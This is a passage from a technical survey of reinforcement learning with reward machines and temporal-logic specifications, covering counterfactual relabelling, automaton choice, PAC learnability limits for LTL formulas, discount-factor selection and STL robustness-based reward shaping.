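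A designer can write a reward machine directly or compile one from a formula. Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format for many specification languages, so that researchers need not write a learning algorithm for each language. Reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions, but counting without limit requires richer machines.

The larger benefit is that the agent can use the machine's structure to learn faster. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent. Their main algorithm, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), relabels each experience for every machine state.

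Suppose the robot is in a cell just west of B, has not yet been to A, and moves east into B. The agent's real experience is the first row below. Since the agent has the machine, it can also work out what the same move would have earned if the machine had been in "seeking B":

| | Machine state before | Move | Reward | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Seeking A | east into B | 0 | Seeking A |
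| Relabelled | Seeking B | east into B | 1 | Done |

The learning algorithm trains on both rows. If its Q-values start at 0 and it moves them halfway towards each new target, its estimate for going east from that cell while seeking B rises to 0.5. The robot therefore starts learning to deliver a box before it has ever picked one up. Without relabelling, it would get its first reward only on completing a delivery.

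The relabelled row is valid training data because the machine state has no effect on how the robot moves. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) states that an observed environment transition is a valid sample for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to show that tabular Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy for the reward machine, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and machine state.

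The gain depends on how the designer describes the environment. If the robot's state still included the "carrying the box" entry, the relabelled row would describe a robot seeking B without a box. That combination never occurs in a real run, so using the row to update a table of Q-values would not help.

The 2018 version of the algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), used the same experiences as CRM but kept a separate set of Q-values for each machine state. The two are identical when the Q-values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input, which is much easier to program. In a test with moving coloured balls, the two performed about equally well, although CRM needed a larger network.

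### An early experiment with a running robot

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these ideas on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints. The task was to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap and subtracted a small penalty at each step for using large forces. All agents learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a 2016 method for training neural networks to choose continuous actions. The results are averages over 20 runs.

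With CRM, the robot completed about 9 laps by the end of training. With a hierarchical method that learned a separate policy for each move between machine states, it completed about 6. The hierarchical method's policy for reaching a point did not account for what came next, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot, whereas the CRM agent learned to brake before turning. DDPG alone, trained on the product without relabelling, did no better than random movement even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

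The researchers also designed a task to suit the hierarchical method, in which the robot had to pass a series of markers and earned a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Relabelling adds little there, because no machine state earns the large reward until the robot has reached the last marker. The hierarchical agent reached the last marker in under 90 steps. The CRM agent took about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

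Relabelling also increases computing time, because the agent learns from several experiences at every step. In a small office gridworld, training on one task took 11.9 seconds with CRM and 2.5 seconds without. When one network learned ten tasks with the coloured balls, training took about 23 hours with CRM and 3 hours without.

These experiments are several years old and compare variants of older algorithms, so they show how much relabelling helps those algorithms but not how well a current method would do without it. *About Time* (2025) extends the idea to reward machines with clocks, which can express deadlines, by considering what the agent would have earned if it had acted at a different time. This led to higher returns and faster completion on a taxi task and a frozen-lake task.

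### Tasks without an end

Suppose the robot must patrol, visiting A and B repeatedly forever. In LTL this is "always eventually at A, and always eventually at B", or G F A ∧ G F B. "Always eventually at A" means that at every point in the run a visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot visits A infinitely often. No finite run can show whether the formula holds, because the robot could still start or stop patrolling afterwards. The automaton therefore cannot have a "done" state.

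A Büchi automaton solves this by marking some of its moves as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes accepting moves infinitely often. The patrol needs only two states. The automaton goes from "seeking A" to "seeking B" when the robot reaches A, and back when the robot reaches B. Only the move back is accepting, since it completes a round. If the robot stays at A forever, the automaton never makes that move and rejects the run.

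The obvious reward, 1 for each accepting move, favors policies that make accepting moves more often, which the formula does not require. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that always makes an accepting move every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, makes an accepting move at every step and otherwise never makes one. The average reward per step is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, although the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability only 0.5.

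They fix this by ending the run with a small probability at each accepting move and giving a reward of 1 only when that happens. A run with infinitely many accepting moves is then certain to end with the reward eventually, however slowly the robot patrols. Without discounting, the reliable policy has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.5. A run that makes a few accepting moves and then gets stuck can also get the reward by chance, so the probability of ending must be small enough, and how small depends on the environment.

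The patrol also raises a problem for a robot that learns while it works and is never returned to the start. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, observe that even if the robot can always get from any cell to any other, the product may contain automaton states that it can never leave, such as "failed". They construct reward machines without such traps and have the robot maximize the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Their method covers formulas that no finite run can violate, such as the patrol, but not the patrol with "never enter O" added.

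### Why the choice of automaton matters

Many automata can represent the same formula, and some are much easier to learn from. Difficulties arise with formulas such as "eventually always at B" (F G B), which require the robot to settle at B for good. If a Büchi automaton accepted at every step the robot spent at B, it would also accept the run of a robot that kept leaving and coming back. Rejecting that run would require identifying the robot's last arrival at B, which is impossible from the labels so far. No deterministic Büchi automaton can represent this formula.

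A Rabin automaton can require the agent to eventually stay in B, because it has a second list of moves that may happen only finitely often, such as leaving B. Each pair of lists, one good and one bad, gives one way of accepting. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues used these lists to reward the agent for good moves and penalize it for bad ones. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can fail when a formula's automaton has two such pairs.

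Their counterexample has four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner, the two cells next to it are goals, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The robot can rest or go, and going takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The formula requires it to settle in either goal and never enter the forbidden cell, so it should go once and then rest. But each goal has its own pair of lists, and the reward uses only one pair, which the designer must pick in advance. A robot rewarded only for the left-hand goal will go again if it lands on the right-hand one, which takes it either to the forbidden cell or back to the start. If each direction is equally likely, its probability of success x satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3, whereas going once and then resting always succeeds.

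Most later work therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These have an initial part with no accepting moves and a final part in which the labels determine every move. The agent chooses when to cross from the first part to the second by taking an extra action. For "eventually always at B", crossing over amounts to predicting that the robot will never leave B again. Every later step at B is accepting, but if the robot leaves B, the run is permanently rejected.

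The agent can safely make the automaton's choices only if it can do so without knowing the future. Suppose an automaton accepts every sequence of coin tosses, but only through a run that guesses each toss correctly in advance. Every sequence satisfies the formula, but the agent's chance of guessing correctly forever is 0. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, letting the agent choose doesn't change the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Suitably constructed limit-deterministic automata have this property, and so do some other kinds.

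Among the automata that are good for MDPs, three features affect how fast an agent learns:

- **Few options at each choice.** An untrained agent chooses at random. If a run requires three correct choices in a row, the agent gets them right one time in 8 with two options each, and one time in 512 with eight.
- **Cautiousness.** Before it learns to stay at B, the robot may pass through it many times. If the automaton lets it place its bet on every visit, it will usually bet too early and lose. An automaton that offers the bet only after two consecutive steps at B prevents many of these mistakes.
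- **Forgiveness.** Some automata let the agent go back on a wrong choice, while others make the first one final.

Hahn and colleagues tested three automata for one formula on a cart that must balance a pole while satisfying either "eventually always x" or "always eventually y". They compared a limit-deterministic automaton, one with at most two options per choice, and a handmade forgiving one. On most of the track x and y alternated, so an agent that committed to "eventually always x" there would fail. The automata produced different learning curves with the same training method, though each curve was an average of only three runs.

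The size of the automaton also matters, because the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of automaton states. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) describes size as a major limit on these methods and gives a way to shrink the automata. It also gives a direct construction for formulas of the form "always eventually" followed by something that a finite run can achieve. The worst-case complexity of this construction is singly exponential in the length of the formula, instead of doubly exponential.

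For patrols, *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) instead uses a slightly larger automaton, which has a separate set of accepting moves for each place and records which sets the robot has visited recently. The robot earns a reward for reaching a place it has not visited for some time, so it gets feedback at both A and B without first completing a round.

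### What the designer must supply

Compiling the formula and constructing the product are automatic, but someone has to choose the propositions and write the labelling function. This is easy on a grid, where each cell has a known label. Camacho and colleagues point out that when a state consists of the pixels of a camera image, a designer needs a detector for each proposition before any formula can refer to it. For example, a robot arm told to put the cup on the shelf needs a program that detects from the image whether the cup is on the shelf.

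The method also assumes that the detectors' output is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems, and that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to. The methods they reviewed for learning a reward machine from experience made the same assumption. Researchers were still working on unreliable detection in late 2026, for example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

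## What can be proved about learning from a formula

Every formula defines the task exactly, because each run either satisfies it or doesn't. Each policy therefore has a definite probability of satisfying the formula, even if nobody knows what that probability is. It is harder to prove, before training, how good the learned policy will be. Such a guarantee depends on the formula and on what the designer knows about the environment.

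The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, such as 0.05, and a failure probability δ, such as 0.1. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee if, after some number of samples N, its policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, where a sample is one try of an action in a state. The designer must be able to calculate N in advance from ε, δ, the size of the formula and the numbers of states and actions. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them and so couldn't tell when to stop.

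Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. They rely on a property that Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call robustness, meaning that a small error in the estimated probabilities lowers the return only slightly. Discounting helps because small errors take time to build up, and events far in the future hardly affect the return.

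### Formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves PAC results for formulas it calls finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, called the horizon, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. For example, "deliver the box within 30 steps, without entering O in that time" is finitary, with H = 30, but "eventually deliver the box" is not.

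A finitary formula can be converted into a reward without loss. The agent receives 0 on every step before step H, then 1 on step H if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Without discounting, a policy's expected return equals its probability of satisfying the formula. Discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, γᴴ⁻¹, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Paying at the horizon, and not at the moment of success, makes the difference. In the warehouse, the short route takes ten steps and stays out of O in 95% of runs, while the long route takes twenty steps and always stays out. With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, the returns are:

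| When the agent receives the 1 | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| On delivery | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| On step 30 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The long route is more likely to satisfy the formula, and it has the higher return only when the payment waits until step 30.

To learn from this reward, the agent must track its cell, the automaton state and the number of steps taken. On a floor of 100 cells, with two unfinished automaton states and 30 time steps, there are up to 6,000 combinations, compared with 200 without the step count. Yang and colleagues complete their proof by applying a known PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

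The guarantee covers the task with its time limit, which the designer has to choose. With H = 15, the long route always fails and the short one becomes best. A long enough limit avoids this but makes the learning problem larger. The reward is also sparse. Plain LTL is clumsy for expressing time limits. As Yang and colleagues point out, "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, while other specification languages state this briefly.

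### A reliable route with a low return

Without a time limit, there is no last step on which to give the reward, and the conversion can fail. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two ways to reach a goal. The shortcut reaches it on the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The detour leads to a holding area, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.01 on each step. The agent waits there for 100 steps on average, but the detour satisfies the formula "eventually at the goal" with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the shortcut.

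Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, where it stays forever, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying at the goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the moment of arrival. The expected returns are:

- Shortcut: 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5
- Detour: 10 × (0.9² × 0.01)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.74

The fraction in the second line is the average of 0.9ᵏ over all possible arrival steps k. The shortcut's return is about six times as high, so an algorithm that maximizes return learns the policy that fails half the time.

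A high enough discount factor γ corrects the ranking here. If the chance of getting through is c on each step, the detour has the higher return only when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). For c = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.9901, so a designer who sets γ to 0.999 gets the right policy. If c were 0.0005, the threshold would be about 0.9995, and the same γ would give the wrong policy. Any fixed γ below 1 gives the wrong policy when c is small enough, and the designer does not know c.

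A cleverer reward would not help. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward works for "eventually at the goal" in every environment if the designer must fix the reward and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities. The result holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, so reward machines cannot escape it. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose some reward works. Take a version of the environment in which the shortcut always reaches the goal and the holding area has no exit. The shortcut must then have a higher return than the detour, by some margin m.
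2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all further rewards together add up to less than half of m.
3. Now give the holding area an exit to the goal that is so unlikely to open that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting after t steps. Also let the shortcut fail very occasionally. The returns change too little to close the gap, so the shortcut still has the higher return. But the detour now satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the shortcut with slightly less.

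A small change to the proof gives the same result for formulas such as "always not in O".

### Two environments that look the same

An algorithm could avoid this problem by estimating satisfaction probabilities directly instead of maximizing a return, but Yang and colleagues show that it would still have no PAC guarantee. In a version of their example, a robot stands in front of two buttons and must satisfy "eventually at B". Each press of the correct button opens the door to B with probability p, and each press of the other locks the robot in a closet forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The left button is correct in one environment, and the right button is correct in the other.

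A robot that keeps pressing the correct button reaches B with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never does. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within 0.05 of the best possible probability in both.

Suppose the algorithm may use N presses for learning. With probability (1 − p)ᴺ, nothing happens on any of them, and the robot has then seen exactly the same thing in both environments. Whatever policy the algorithm chooses, it will be wrong in at least one of them. In one of the two environments, then, the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping that below δ requires

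N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this gives at least 161 presses if p is 0.01, at least 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any N the designer computes without knowing p is too small for some value of p. The proof also covers algorithms that can try any action in any state without first having to travel there, so that ability does not help.

The argument does not apply to discounted rewards, because the wrong choice then loses very little return. If p is one in a million, γ is 0.9 and the robot receives 1 for every step at B, the best policy has an expected return of only about 0.00009, out of a possible 10. A robot that presses the wrong button loses only that 0.00009, even though it loses its entire chance of satisfying the formula.

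Constraints have the same problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for formulas that require something always to hold. For example, a robot might have two bays to park in and a rule that it must never enter O. One bay is safe, but in the other the robot has a tiny chance on each step of sliding into O, so over an endless run it is certain to do so. No finite number of uneventful steps shows which bay is safe, and raising the chance of sliding from zero to one in a million lowers the probability that parking there satisfies the formula from 1 to 0.

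Converting the formula into a reward in a modified copy of the environment does not restore the guarantee. Alur and colleagues consider constructions that simulate a new environment by taking at most one real step for each simulated one, such as forming the product with an automaton or ending runs at random. They show that no such construction can convert "always" formulas into discounted rewards so that every policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. They leave open whether allowing unlimited real steps per simulated step would help.

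### Exactly which formulas allow a guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee in every environment if and only if it is finitary. They extend the two-button argument to every other formula by finding a repeating pattern that the run can always break. For the patrol formula, the pattern is driving from A to B and back. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but getting stuck after any number of rounds violates it. If the robot repeats the pattern while it waits for something to happen, finding the best policy is as hard as finding the right button.

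| Formula | What a finite run can show | PAC guarantee in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| At B within 30 steps | that it is true or that it is false | yes |
| Not in O for the first 30 steps | that it is true or that it is false | yes |
| Eventually at B | only that it is true | no |
| Always not in O | only that it is false | no |
| Always eventually at A | neither | no |

They also checked whether existing algorithms run into this limit. In the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and gave the algorithms up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 with more samples, but the number of samples needed for a 90% chance climbed steeply as p fell. So someone who doesn't know p cannot tell from the sample count whether an algorithm has probably succeeded.

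The theorem is about the worst-case environment, and learning may be much easier in a typical one. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

### Choosing the discount for the environment

The impossibility results assume that the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities, but for any given environment and LTL formula, suitable rewards exist. Alur and colleagues review a method by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues that uses two discount factors on the product of the environment and an automaton. The method discounts steps in accepting states by γ₁ and gives them a reward of 1 − γ₁, so staying at a goal forever has a value of exactly 1. It discounts all other steps by a larger factor, γ₂, and gives them no reward. If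 γ₂ is 0.9999 in the shortcut example, the detour has a value of about 0.99 and the shortcut about 0.50, close to their satisfaction probabilities.

The method is correct once the discount factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the transition probabilities. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) criticize this whole family of methods for the same dependence in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*. Hahn and colleagues' technique of ending runs at random has a parameter whose required value also depends on the transition probabilities, and Alur and colleagues report that users simply give it a large default value.

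Setting the discount factor γ very close to 1 to be safe means that learning needs more samples. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) lists the best achievable number of samples for a discounted reward as proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) per state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the tolerated loss of return. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so if ε is a fixed share of that maximum, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.9999 then requires a thousand times as many samples.

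Discounting only the steps that earn a reward also protects slow but reliable policies. Waiting then does not reduce the return, and the detour is worth exactly twice as much as the shortcut at any discount factor. Hahn and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and the eventual discounting of Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) uses the same principle. Jothimurugan and colleagues credit it with preserving optimal behaviour. For patrols, the discount factor on rewarded steps still has to be close to 1. With a factor of 0.9, a robot that completes ten rounds and then breaks down earns 0.65 of the maximum, although it has violated the formula. The PAC impossibility result still applies, since it covers every algorithm.

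### Knowing how rare a transition can be

If the designer knows a lower bound on all the nonzero transition probabilities, PAC guarantees become possible for every LTL formula. In the two-button environment, suppose the designer knows that p is at least 0.01. If a button can open the door, the chance that it fails to open it in n presses is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 459 presses. The robot can therefore rule out a button with high confidence after enough failed presses, and the designer can compute N.

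Majumdar and colleagues point out that an early algorithm of this kind, published by Voloshin and colleagues in 2022, needs to sample any action from any state, which is impractical when nobody can place a robot in an arbitrary state. The algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues needs only ordinary runs from a fixed start. It first uses the lower bound to learn which transitions are possible, which reduces the formula to reaching certain good states while avoiding bad ones. It then keeps an interval of plausible values for each transition probability and follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable values in those intervals.

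They prove that regret, the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over all episodes so far, grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. The designer can stop training once the proven bound on the average is small enough. On a gridworld, their algorithm needed fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that low regret still allows infinitely many bad policies. For example, an algorithm that fails completely only on episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has regret of about the square root of the number of episodes.

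Wagner and colleagues worked out almost exactly how many samples are needed to learn from formulas that require the agent to visit some set of states infinitely often, as on a patrol. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, learning takes 1/p + B/ε² samples for each state and action. Here p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities, and B is a bound on the transient time, the average time a run can take to settle into the part of the environment it will keep revisiting. With B = 100 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 40,000. The first term is only 1,000 if p is 0.001, but it is a million if p is one in a million, and then most of the samples go to finding rare transitions.

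A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term, and that a bound on B alone is not enough for patrols. For formulas that only require reaching a goal, a bound on B is enough, and B/ε² samples suffice. In the two-button environment the transient time is 1/p, so a designer who knows a bound on B also knows how rare the crucial transition can be.

Other facts about the environment can serve the same purpose. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a mixing time T, which measures how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. According to Wagner and colleagues, the total number of samples grows as T³/ε⁴ and as the cube of the number of states. A 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu must be given the set of possible transitions, and one from 2024 requires a bound on how long runs take. A physical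 robot's designer may know some of these things from engineering data, but the guarantee depends on that knowledge being correct. For example, a designer who assumes that p is at least 0.01 when it is 0.0001 will stop too early.

When no such fact is available, an algorithm can still report how well it has done. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a set time and returns a policy and a value of ε for it. That value can be 1, in which case the method guarantees nothing about the policy.

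### Changing what the formula means

A designer can also keep the notation of temporal logic and change its meaning. In discounted LTL, which Alur and colleagues studied in 2023, events count for more the sooner they happen. If the discount is 0.9, a run that reaches the goal on its tenth step satisfies "eventually at the goal" to a degree of about 0.35. The average degree is 0.45 for the shortcut and about 0.07 for the detour, so the shortcut is the better policy under this logic. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that this kind of logic reduces directly to discounted rewards.

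Learning guarantees are easier to obtain for relaxed forms of LTL with fixed discount factors. Yang and colleagues conjectured that these objectives allow PAC guarantees, and *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general sufficient condition, computable continuity. Roughly, an objective is continuous if events late enough in a run can change its value only slightly. Ordinary "eventually" is not continuous, because reaching the goal for the first time on step one million still changes the value from 0 to 1. The drawback of a discounted logic is that the designer must again choose a number that trades speed against reliability, as with an ordinary reward. A reader who takes "eventually" literally will also misunderstand the task.

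### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A weaker aim is for the policy to approach the best one as training continues, with no guarantee of how long that will take. Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could do this for all LTL formulas without prior knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) solved it by using the average reward per step over an endless run instead of a discounted sum. A finite wait doesn't affect this average, so in the shortcut example the detour scores 1 and the shortcut 0.5.

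Under a long-run average objective, the reward needs memory to express some tasks. Suppose a robot must visit its charger exactly once. With any Markovian reward, a robot that makes the visit, returns to its cell and waits there forever has the same long-run average as one that never leaves the cell, because a single trip doesn't affect the average. This holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A reward machine that counts visits can distinguish the two by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

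Alur and colleagues had shown that a reward machine that reads only the labels is not enough for patrols, because a robot that visits A infinitely often but extremely rarely satisfies the formula and has almost the same average reward as one that never visits. Le and colleagues' machines also take the robot's states and actions as input. They give a reward of 1 per step to a robot that settles into one of a set of fixed routines, each of which satisfies the formula, so a slow routine receives as much reward per step as a fast one. The learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. Its policies converge to the best one with probability 1, but the designer never knows how far they are from it.

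Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger result for formulas that require reaching a goal, which is the core problem in learning any LTL formula. Their algorithm works in stages, and with probability 1, every policy it produces after some stage is optimal. The algorithm does not know the smallest transition probability, so in stage k it assumes that this probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a tolerance and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ each. The assumption is eventually true, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee. Later the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

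The designer cannot compute that stage without knowing the environment, and in the worst case it comes very late. For an environment with four states, two actions and probabilities in whole hundredths, the bound on the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which the tolerance reaches only after some 130 stages. In experiments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, however, the policy's success rate settled after a median of two stages. On one benchmark, the proven upper and lower bounds on the best satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16, long after the agent had found a good policy. The implementation included practical adjustments, and the method has to build an explicit model of the environment, which limits it to fairly small environments.

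### How this compares with the guarantee for potentials

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. No conversion of the formula "eventually at the goal" into a discounted reward preserves them for all transition probabilities. Algorithms that learn to satisfy such formulas either need some prior knowledge of the environment or guarantee only eventual success, with no known bound on how long it will take.

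But the theorem on potentials only relates the task reward to a shaped version of itself, so shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. In the shortcut example, a potential of 2 on the starting state lowers the shortcut's return from 4.5 to 2.5 and the detour's from 0.74 to −1.26. The gap remains 3.76, as it would with any other potential. The agent therefore goes on taking the shortcut, even though the proof that shaping is harmless is correct. The formula "eventually at the goal" identifies the detour as the better policy, but it does not guarantee that an agent will learn this in a given time.

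For finitary formulas, the two guarantees combine. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the horizon if the formula is true and adds a shaping reward based on a potential. The potential depends on the robot's cell, the automaton state and the step count, and is 0 at the end of the run. The policy most likely to satisfy the formula still has the highest return, and a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is equally close to optimal for the formula.

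## Shaping rewards computed from a formula

A shaping reward speeds up learning only if it contains information about the task, and a formula already provides some. The warehouse formula specifies an order of visits and an area to avoid. If its propositions compare measurements with thresholds, it also provides a way to calculate how far a run fell short of satisfying it. Several methods turn this information into rewards at every step. Some guarantee that the best policy stays the same, while others give up that guarantee to speed up learning.

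### Why a reward for success alone teaches slowly

Suppose the warehouse robot, exploring at random, reaches A in one run out of 50 and goes on to B in one out of 50 of those. In 2,500 runs, it reaches A about 50 times and delivers a box once. If only a delivery earns a reward, the other 49 pickups earn 0, the same as runs in which the robot goes nowhere.

The robot doesn't learn the whole route from its first delivery either. Simple Q-learning updates the Q-value of each move as the robot makes it, using the Q-values of the next cell. On a twenty-step route, the first delivery raises only the Q-value of the last move. The second delivery by the same route raises the Q-value of the second-to-last move, and the first move's Q-value doesn't rise until the twentieth delivery.

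Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng warn in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* that rewards given only for completing the task can require hundreds of thousands of exploratory runs. The problem is worse in an unreliable environment, where an agent may do most of the task well, fail at the end by chance and learn nothing from the attempt.

### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for measurements such as distances and speeds. Its propositions are inequalities, and its operators can have time windows, as in "eventually within 30 seconds". Because each proposition compares a measurement with a threshold, a program can calculate a robustness score for a whole run. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size gives the margin. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward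 Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use the standard rules:

- A proposition's score is the amount by which the measurement clears its threshold.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over the current and later steps, and "always" takes the minimum.

In the warehouse, "at A" means that the robot is within 0.5 metres of the centre of A. The score for "at A" is 0.5 minus the robot's distance from that centre, and "at B" is scored the same way. The score for "not in O" is the robot's distance from the edge of O. The table shows one run at four moments, with distances in metres.

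| Moment | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score "at A" | Score "at B" | Score "not in O" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | −2.5 | −5.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.3 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 0.1 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The task is "eventually (at A and eventually at B), and always not in O", and the calculation works from the inside out:

1. The best score for B still to come is 0.4 at every moment, so "eventually at B" scores 0.4 throughout.
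2. "At A and eventually at B" takes the smaller of the score for A and 0.4, which gives −2.5, 0.3, −2.0 and −4.4.
3. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, 0.3.
4. "Always not in O" takes the smallest score in the last column, 0.4.
5. The "and" between the two halves takes the smaller of 0.3 and 0.4, so the run scores 0.3.

The run satisfies the formula with 0.3 metres to spare, and the visit to A sets that margin. If the robot had stopped one metre from the centre of B, the run would have failed with a score of −0.5, and if it had stopped at moment 3, it would have failed with a score of −2.0. A learning algorithm can use that difference, whereas a reward for success alone would be 0 in both cases.

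The minimum also hides progress. A robot that drives to A, picks up the box and stops there scores −4.5, because it is still five metres from B. A robot that skips A and stops halfway between A and B scores −2.0, although it has achieved nothing. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) call this masking in *HPRS*, because one term determines the score and the others have no influence on it.

A robustness score also depends on the whole run, so it is not a Markovian reward. Berducci and colleagues report that Li, Vasile and Belta (2017) used the score of the complete run as the return, so the agent receives it only at the end. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) instead scored a sliding window of recent steps, which gives more frequent feedback.

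### High scores and frequent failures

Maximizing the average robustness score can favour a policy that fails more often. Suppose a careful policy satisfies the formula in 90% of runs with a score of 0.1, and scores −1 in the rest. A bold policy satisfies it in only 50% of runs, but with a score of 1, and scores −0.2 when it fails. Their averages are:

- Careful: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01
- Bold: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4

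An algorithm that maximizes the average score learns the bold policy, which fails five times as often. The rules for single runs are correct, but averaging lets wide margins in some runs make up for violations in others. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai avoid maximizing expected robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

Raising negative scores to 0 would still give the wrong ranking, with averages of 0.09 and 0.5. Replacing each score with 1 for success and 0 for failure gives the right ranking, 0.9 against 0.5, but brings back the sparse reward. Robustness scores therefore provide denser feedback but lose the guarantee about the best policy.

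### Paying the score at every step

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) deals with the delay by giving a reward at each step based on the formula's current value. Propositions have values between 0 and 1 instead of true or false, and "not" becomes 1 minus the value. A program turns the formula into a monitor, an automaton with registers that store the running minimum or maximum of each part of the formula. The monitor's size grows linearly with the formula's length. The reward depends on the registers, so it is Markovian only if the agent's state includes them.

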